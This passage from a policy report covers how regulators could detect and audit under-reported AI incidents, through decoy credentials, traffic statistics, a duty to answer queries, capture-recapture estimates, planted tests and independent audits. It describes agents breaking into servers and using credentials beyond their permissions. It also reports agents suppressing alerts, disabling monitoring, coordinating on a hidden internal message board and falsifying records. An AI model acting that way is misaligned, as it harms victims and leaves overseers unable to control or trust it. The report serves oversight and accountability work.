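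| User complaints | The developer's support staff, and the public if users post them | Yes for private complaints, no for public ones | Programmers reported that GPT-5.6 had deleted their files |
| News-based incident databases | The public | Only by keeping the story out of the news | The OECD's monitor recorded those deletions |

Victims' logs are probably the best source of evidence, because the victim has its own reasons to look and doesn't depend on the developer. But logs only help if somebody reads them. Services Australia learned of the break-in to its Medicare portal only when OpenAI wrote to it, nearly three months after the break-in. A victim may also keep quiet, since admitting a break-in can embarrass it too.

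A regulator could make such traces easier to find by planting decoy credentials. Security teams already do this by leaving a password or key that no legitimate user needs in a place where an intruder might look. Any attempt to use it raises an alarm. Decoys in public code and on volunteers' servers would catch agents that collect and try out credentials, as several did in 2026. They produce few false alarms, but human criminals also trigger them, so an alarm doesn't show that an AI system was responsible.

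Cloud companies see traffic from many customers and could notice a sudden burst of connections from one of them to a small website. However, they are often the developer's investors or business partners, and Google largely runs its own data centres. They also have to protect their customers' privacy. It would be reasonable to require them to keep connection records for a set period and search them when a regulator asks about a specific event, but not to inspect everything their customers do.

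User complaints are plentiful and mostly end up with the developer. McGregor (2026), the founder of the AI Incident Database, notes in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that many companies collect complaints and bug reports without calling them incidents. Only complaints that users also make in public reach outsiders. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* is a database entry that began as a set of such complaints. Such databases are a poor measure of how many incidents occur, but a single entry can be enough to prompt a question.

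#### Applying the statistics to websites

Website owners could pool their data much as hospitals do. Each day, a program on each participating site would count the edits, failed logins and attempts to get around a block that came from data centres rather than homes. It would send a central office these counts but not the content.

The German wiki shows how easy some incidents would be to detect. It had hardly any edits until the agents began posting, an average of about 570 times a day. C1 as written can't handle such a quiet site, because the formula divides by the standard deviation, which is zero for a week without edits. With a minimum standard deviation of 0.5, the threshold is 1.5 edits, so a second edit on the same day would raise the alarm. The central office would have known on or soon after 24 May that something odd was happening, but not what or who was causing it.

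A rule that sensitive would produce constant false alarms across 10,000 quiet websites. The office could wait until several unrelated sites reported a similar pattern, or until one exceeded 100 edits in a day. The wiki would still have met one of these thresholds early on. The Medicare breach probably would not have, since a single agent retrieving a few files hardly changes a government portal's daily traffic.

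### What stays invisible

None of these signals covers events that stay inside the developer's systems. In 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents set up a message board on an internal server, and some agents could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Nobody outside the company had a log of either. A model that deceives its developer during a test, or a stolen but unused copy of a model's weights, would also leave no outside trace.

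If incidents don't spread from one to another, the detection formula simplifies to *d*/*p*, the average number of incidents before detection. Here *p* is the chance that outsiders notice each incident, and *d* is the number they must notice to raise the alarm. If *p* is 1 percent and *d* is 1, about 100 incidents will occur before detection. For events that never leave the developer's network, *p* is close to zero, and better algorithms won't raise it.

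An internal event may still leave an indirect trace. When a developer reports a flaw in a supplier's software, as OpenAI did to JFrog, the supplier could ask how the developer found it. But such traces are rare and easy to explain away, so for purely internal events a regulator has to rely on staff, automatic records and inspections.

### A duty to answer questions

Even a good outside signal usually leaves the most important question open. Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it but not whose agent it was. The developer could often find out from its logs, if someone asked and it had to reply. Formal requests for information and subpoenas already let governments ask, but they are slow tools for investigating a company under suspicion. A verification duty modelled on Articles 9 and 10 would be quicker and more routine. It could work like this:

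1. The regulator may send a request on the basis of credible information from any source, including a victim, a researcher or a newspaper. It needs no proof of harm.
2. If the responsible developer is unknown, the request goes to every developer whose agents could have been involved.
3. Each developer acknowledges the request within 24 hours and preserves any logs that may be relevant.
4. Within 72 hours it answers "yes", "no" or "not yet known", and lists the records it has searched and any that are missing.
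5. A developer that answers "not yet known" sends an update every week until it can give a final answer.
6. If a developer doesn't reply, the regulator tells the people affected what it knows. If the danger is serious enough, it also tells the public.
7. Every three months the regulator publishes how many requests each developer received, how quickly it answered and how many are still open.

WHO has no equivalent of the second rule, because a rumour of disease is normally about a named country. The last rule would avoid the gap in WHO's figures for 2025. The regulator should also keep its sources confidential by default, because an employee may have supplied the tip. WHO needs a special reason to keep a source confidential.

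A knowingly false answer should bring the full penalty for concealment. A developer that honestly answers "yes" should get some reduction in its penalty, but a smaller one than if it had reported the incident before anyone asked.

#### What the duty would have changed in 2026

This would have helped most in the wiki case, where a moderator noticed the strange traffic in June. If he had complained to a regulator on, say, 15 June and the regulator had sent its request the same day, OpenAI's answer would have been due on 18 June, 78 days before the researchers published their report.

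The duty to answer requests would have helped only slightly in the Hugging Face case. A request on 16 July, when Hugging Face announced the attack, would have required an answer by 19 July, one day before OpenAI worked out its role without a request. The duty would not have helped in the Medicare case, because no outsider had noticed the breach and so none would have known to ask.

Questions also drew responses from developers in two other cases. Google disclosed the Gemini break-ins after a newspaper asked, although it had no legal duty to answer. OpenAI replied that it could not confirm the alleged attack on the software registry RubyGems. Under the duty, OpenAI would also have had to list the records it had searched, which would help outsiders judge whether it had found nothing or had hardly looked.

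### The case against a verification duty

#### It relies on the suspect's own answer

A developer willing to hide an incident may also lie about it when asked, and one with poor logs can truthfully answer that it found nothing. Either answer could lead the regulator to drop a well-founded suspicion. The Wuhan outbreak is a reason to worry about this. China answered WHO in January 2020, but local officials were controlling the case numbers, and outsiders got a misleading picture for more than two weeks.

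The duty to answer therefore achieves little unless the regulator can check some of the answers against the original logs. It does make concealment harder, because a manager can hide an incident by doing nothing only until a request arrives. After that, somebody has to write a false statement and list the records that supposedly support it.

#### It creates evidence for lawsuits

McGregor explains that companies avoid keeping detailed records of the harm their AI systems do, because plaintiffs can obtain these records and use them in court. A duty to search for incidents and describe the results would add to the records. Companies might respond by logging less or deleting logs sooner, and then both the regulator and their own engineers would know less.

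McGregor advises governments to begin with security incidents, where companies and officials have shared information for decades and the politics are easier. A verification duty could start there too, since outsiders are most likely to notice break-ins and misused credentials. The law could bar plaintiffs from using the answer as evidence but still let them obtain the underlying logs. A minimum retention period would address early deletion of those logs. A duty limited to security incidents would leave out harms such as a chatbot's bad advice to a suicidal user, which may hurt more people than break-ins do.

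#### It could swamp developers with false leads

If only 7 percent of alarms are real, as in the earlier example, most requests will concern false alarms. Rivals and cranks could also invent reports to waste a developer's time, and searching billions of agent runs for one connection is expensive. The regulator therefore has to filter reports before sending requests. WHO staff scan tens of thousands of items a month, but WHO sent only 255 requests in 2025. An AI regulator that sent each of six developers one request a week would get about 312 answers a year, and most could be a short "no" if the developers kept searchable records of the outside addresses their agents contact.

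A large company can keep that sort of record cheaply, but a small one may not be able to, so the duty should apply only to developers that run agents on a large scale. A small company's agent can also break into a server, so the regulator would have to investigate some cases by other means.

#### It warns the developer

A regulator's request shows the developer what outsiders already know. A dishonest developer could confirm only that much, or use the details to work out which employee had talked. WHO has the same problem, because the treaty obliges it to tell a government what it has heard. An AI regulator could give the approximate time and the type of target but withhold a detail such as the exact address the agent contacted. If the developer then supplied the correct address, the regulator would know that someone had searched the logs.

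## Measuring and auditing under-reporting

A regulator can't judge a developer's claim to have had few incidents without some idea of how many there were. Suppose developers A and B each ran 1 million agent tasks last year, and A reported 20 incidents while B reported four. B may have safer systems, or it may report a smaller share of its incidents.

The number of reports depends on more than safety, as Mengesha and colleagues note:

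reports = amount of use × incidents per use × share of incidents reported

If developer A reported 20 incidents and developer B reported 4, A might look more dangerous. But if those reports covered 80 percent of A's incidents and 10 percent of B's, A had 25 incidents and B had 40, so B was more dangerous if both developers' systems were used equally. A regulator can measure use by requiring developers to state how many agent tasks they ran. A low number of reports per task could still mean either that a developer has few incidents or that it reports few of them, and telling these apart takes evidence that the developer doesn't control.

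### Estimating the missing incidents

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them and putting them back. If 30 percent of a later catch carry marks, the original catch was probably about 30 percent of all the fish. A regulator with two separately compiled lists of incidents can use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the total number of incidents.

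Suppose that developers officially report 60 incidents in a year, that victims, researchers and journalists find 40, and that 12 are on both lists. The official list then includes 30 percent of what the outsiders found (12 of 40). If the outsiders' list is a fair sample, developers reported about 30 percent of all incidents, and the total is about 200:

total ≈ official reports × outsiders' finds ÷ incidents on both lists = 60 × 40 ÷ 12 = 200

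The two lists together contain 88 different incidents (60 + 40 − 12), so about 112 are on neither.

The estimate depends heavily on how many incidents appear on both lists. With eight shared incidents it would be 300, and with 16 it would be 150. If a developer reports "unexpected network access" and a website's owner complains of spam, a clerk may not realise that both describe the same event, and the estimate will be too high. To help prevent such errors, both lists need dates and the names of the affected websites or organisations.

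#### Why the estimate is usually too low

The formula assumes that being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. In practice, an attack that shuts down a company's website is easy for outsiders to notice and hard for the developer to leave out. The next table shows how such conspicuous incidents distort the result.

| | Conspicuous | Obscure | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number of incidents | 100 | 400 | 500 |
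| Officially reported | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Found by outsiders | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Expected on both lists | 12 | 0.5 | 12.5 |

The lists are almost the same as before, and the formula again gives about 200 (60 × 40 ÷ 12.5 = 192). But there were 500 incidents, so developers reported 12 percent of them, not 30 percent.

Estimating the two groups separately gives the right answer for the conspicuous incidents (40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100). It hardly helps with the obscure ones, because at most one or two of them appear on both lists, which makes the estimate little better than a guess. A regulator should normally treat 200 as a minimum.

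The estimate can also be too high if outsiders search only for incidents that the official reports left out, because few incidents will then be on both lists. Incidents inside a developer's own network have almost no chance of reaching the outsiders' list, so the method can't measure how many of those go unreported.

The evaluator METR may already be compiling a second list. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* mentions that METR had documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies. This list would be suitable only if METR had found the incidents without relying on the companies' reports.

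### What a public database missed about self-driving cars

Abraham and colleagues tested how much one can learn from a public list of incidents alone. They sorted each type of AI incident into one of six phases, much as health agencies classify the stages of an epidemic.

| Phase | Meaning |
|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | Nobody has recorded an incident, which doesn't mean that none has happened |
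| Rare occurrence | Incidents appear now and then, with no sustained growth |
| Rapid expansion and unmitigated | Incidents grow faster than use of the system |
| Endemic and unmitigated | Incidents settle at a high level, and countermeasures have made little difference |
| Endemic and mitigated | Incidents continue, but less often and less severely |
| Rare and mitigated | Incidents are infrequent and mild because controls work |

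Governments could monitor incident types in the first two phases and send investigators when a type is expanding or has become endemic without mitigation.

Self-driving cars offered a rare chance to check this classification. California requires companies that test them on public roads to report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year, and penalizes those that don't. Abraham and colleagues applied the same statistical rules to these reports and to the self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database, which relies on press coverage.

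From January 2019 to February 2025, the database never recorded more than four incidents in a month, while the official reports reached 22. In 54 percent of the months, the database had no incidents, so the rules put those months in the phase "no evidenced occurrence", even though California received at least one collision report in each of them.

The two classifications agreed in 15.3 percent of months. If the phases had been shuffled at random, they would still have agreed in 9.7 percent. A score called Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement:

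κ = (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

The database therefore revealed almost nothing about the phase that the official reports indicated. Delays in news coverage don't explain the mismatch, because shifting the database by up to six months in either direction produced no significant correlation. The paper counts 85 months in a period that spans 74, so the exact percentages may be slightly off, but a small correction would hardly improve a score this low.

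Some of the gap exists because newspapers ignore minor crashes. The official record is also imperfect, because the companies write it. In 2024 the self-driving company Cruise admitted giving federal regulators a false report about a 2023 crash. The report omitted that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

#### What expert reading recovered

The researchers then read the database's entries to see what a panel of experts might learn without the official figures. They excluded Teslas, which had human supervisors, and concentrated on California, where nearly all the driving took place. The entries suggested three turning points: Waymo's first incident in February 2016, Cruise's expansion in June 2022, and Cruise's withdrawal after the crash of October 2023.

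Abraham and colleagues match two of these events to important shifts in the official record, around the period of highest risk. The match is approximate, since the nearest shifts were in December 2021 and August 2023. The readers knew the industry's history and had already analysed the official data, so their test was easier than the one a real panel would face. They recovered changes in the amount of driving, but not the number of missing collisions.

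Mileage is still needed to tell whether the cars are getting safer. The number of incidents stayed flat between late 2020 and late 2024, while the number per million miles seemed to fall, though not by a statistically significant amount.

There is no official record of deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, voices or videos. Abraham and colleagues adjusted a count of 296 incidents for media attention and the popularity of deepfake software. They found a lasting rise from March 2022, about a year before the raw count surged. The rise appeared under many settings, but choosing the phase took judgement. Under the six-phase rules it was "endemic and mitigated", but the researchers changed this to "unmitigated" because they saw no evidence that any measure had reduced the problem at a structural level.

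### Warning signs in the reports

A regulator can also look for patterns that honest reporting rarely produces. These patterns don't prove concealment, but they help the regulator decide whose logs to examine.

#### Clusters just below a threshold

Suppose a rule requires an immediate report of any incident that costs an outsider at least $10,000, while smaller ones go into a quarterly log. A developer records 18 incidents that cost between $9,000 and $10,000, and five that cost between $10,000 and $11,000. If the estimates were honest, the two bands should hold similar numbers, and chance would put at least 18 of the 23 incidents below the line only about 0.5 percent of the time. The accident figures of Chinese provinces clustered in the same way below their official ceilings.

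There may be an innocent reason, such as a spending limit that stops agents at $10,000. The regulator can see the pattern only if developers also have to record incidents below the threshold.

#### Developers that report nothing

If comparable developers report four incidents per million agent tasks, a developer that ran 2 million tasks should report about eight. If incidents occur independently, its chance of having none to report is about 0.03 percent (e⁻⁸). A developer that ran 250,000 tasks should report about one, and its chance of having none is 37 percent, so a count of zero is very little evidence of under-reporting. Real incidents often come in groups, which makes a count of zero more likely than these figures suggest.

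The regulator should first ask whether staff know how to report. At the Anhui hospitals that reported no unexplained pneumonia, most doctors hadn't heard of the channel for reporting it.

#### Many serious incidents but few near misses

Near misses should normally outnumber incidents of serious harm. Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurer, estimated in 1931 that there were 300 accidents without injury for every one that caused a major injury. Later researchers have disputed his figures, and nobody knows the ratio for AI, but a regulator can compare the ratios that developers report.

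If organization A reports five serious incidents and 200 near misses, while organization B reports five serious incidents and only three near misses, B may be reporting only incidents that victims would have revealed anyway. Or B may have so few safeguards that its failures nearly always cause harm, which would be at least as worrying.

### Planted tests

A regulator or auditor can measure reporting more directly by staging an event that should produce a report. For example, a program imitating an AI agent could leave a closed test network and use a decoy password to open a server that the auditor owns. One or two senior people at the developer would know about the test. The auditor then tracks how word of the event spreads through the company.

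Suppose 20 planted events produce 14 reports. Of the other six events, two set off no alarm, on-call staff dismiss one, and three lead to reports that get stuck in the legal department. The regulator then knows that the developer reported 70 percent of the events and where the rest were lost. A test of this kind at OpenAI in the spring of 2026 might have shown that on-call staff's findings weren't reaching the people in charge.

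Undercover tests can produce embarrassing results. In 2015 a leak revealed that investigators had smuggled mock weapons and explosives past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts.

A good result calls for more caution. Even if all 20 events produce reports, the developer could still be missing up to about 14 percent of such events, because at that rate all 20 would still be reported about one time in 20 (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). Staff who suspect a test will also be more careful than usual. And managers have less reason to keep quiet about a harmless staged event than about a real disaster, so the reporting rate for serious incidents is probably lower than the rate in the tests.

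The tests carry some risk. A developer could alarm a customer or halt a release because of a test, so the auditor has to be able to reveal it at once, before that happens. If the developer uses the results to punish individuals, staff will put more effort into spotting tests than into reporting incidents.

### Auditing what a developer left out

An auditor with access to the logs can search for incidents that the developer did not report. A random sample of all activity is unlikely to include rare incidents. For example, if 100 of 10 million agent tasks led to unreported incidents, a random sample of 10,000 tasks would contain an average of 0.1 of those 100 tasks.

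Sampling works better when it targets records likely to contain incidents, such as alarms that staff closed as harmless. Suppose a developer reported 20 incidents and closed 2,000 alarms. An auditor re-examines 200 of the closed alarms and decides that six should have been reported. That implies about 60 unreported incidents among the 2,000 closed alarms, so the developer reported about a quarter of the total (20 of 80). The true share is lower if some incidents never set off an alarm.

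#### The experiment in Gujarat

An audit like this is only as good as the auditor's willingness to report bad news. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to have their pollution audited, and they chose and paid the auditors themselves. An auditor who reported illegal emissions risked losing a customer. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement in a two-year experiment with 473 plants. For about half of them, chosen at random, the rules changed:

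- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee from a central fund.
- Technicians later returned to some plants and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors typically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. They reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but 59 percent exceeded it in the repeated measurements.

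The new rules made auditors about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Auditing firms that worked under both sets of rules were more truthful under the new ones, so their incentives seem to have mattered more than their character. The plants then reduced their pollution.

Random assignment of plants makes this strong evidence that the new rules worked as a package. It is less clear how much each rule contributed, especially whether central payment would have achieved much without the repeated measurements. Measuring a chimney's emissions again is also easier than finding an unrecorded incident. The nearest equivalent for AI is to have another auditor review a sample of the same logs, which requires developers to keep them.

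### The outside investigation of OpenAI

OpenAI chose its own investigators when it asked METR to examine the attack on Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms:

- OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July. Virtually all the agent records that the investigators read dated from 7 July or later.
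- The terms excluded earlier incidents during training, a later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's investigation and plans for repairs.
- Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for six days.
- OpenAI could remove any non-public information beyond the general terms of the work. METR could state whether it had removed anything important without explanation, and reported that it had not.
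- METR took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

The investigators read messages and files that about 1,200 agents had exchanged, and found that about 700 of those agents had joined the attack. They also found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7 percent of the records they evaluated, although only on a small scale. Auditors therefore need log copies that agents can't alter.

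METR answered questions about the agents' conduct, not the company's, and the dates it covered left out the first warning signs in late May. The report can't show whether staff passed on warnings promptly or whether managers held any back, which are the main questions in an audit of under-reporting.

#### Why accept such terms

METR had no legal right to enter OpenAI, so refusing the terms would probably have meant learning nothing. The access also grew beyond the planned two days. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice and, after they criticised gaps in the records, supplied a more complete set.

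Another reason METR gave was that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next incident. It admitted that this concern had affected its judgement while drafting, editing and redacting the report, but it stood by its conclusions. The admission is to METR's credit, and it also shows that an investigator who takes no fee can still depend on the company for the next invitation, much as Gujarat's auditors depended on the plants for the next contract.

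A LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI for "extremely restrictive terms" and asked for the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates American air crashes. If companies refused, the commenter wanted legislators to force them to accept investigators after severe enough incidents.

More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter asking that evaluators have full editorial control, no other significant business with the developer, and no payment that depends on their findings. It also asks that they examine how companies train, oversee and safeguard their models. METR met the payment condition but did not have full editorial control, because OpenAI could remove text.

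### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns the AI developer xAI) signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that each company committed to having an "independent external auditor" assess whether its internal controls work, and a committee of its board evaluate the auditor's reports.

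The company therefore chooses its own auditor, and its own directors judge the result. The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines the companies agreed to. Each company must hire its auditor by 31 December 2026 but has until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards in place, so an auditor may have no agreed standards to audit against for the first month. The companies set no date for finishing an audit.

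| | Gujarat experiment | METR at OpenAI | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The researchers, at random | OpenAI | Each company |
| Who pays | A central fund | Nobody, though OpenAI gave free use of its models | Each company, presumably |
| What the auditor examines | Pollution | The agents' behaviour on set dates | Whether internal controls work |
| Who checks the auditor's work | Technicians who repeat measurements | Nobody | Nobody announced so far |
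| Who receives the report | The state's pollution regulator | OpenAI, then the public | A committee of the company's board |

Professional auditors have criticised the accord too. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asked who would audit the auditors, and Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argued for rules to stop careless firms from undercutting careful ones. Both writers work for companies that sell audits and would benefit from such rules, but their concern is plausible because Gujarat's plants could also choose their own auditors.

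The accord's text allows that its steps may later become law, which leaves room to improve them. An office outside the companies could approve a pool of auditors, assign them at random and pay them from a fund that every developer pays into. It could also tell the auditors to examine closed alarms and estimate how many incidents the developer failed to report, because a check of internal controls may not include this work.

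Trump objected after the signing that frontier models are too complex for outsiders to examine easily. That is a fair concern about judging whether a model is safe, and there may be too few qualified firms for a large pool. But checking whether an agent used a password nobody had given it, and whether anyone reported this, mostly requires access to the logs. Developers would have better grounds to object to an auditor that also works for a rival. The office could let each developer reject one auditor a year, as long as the reason is published.
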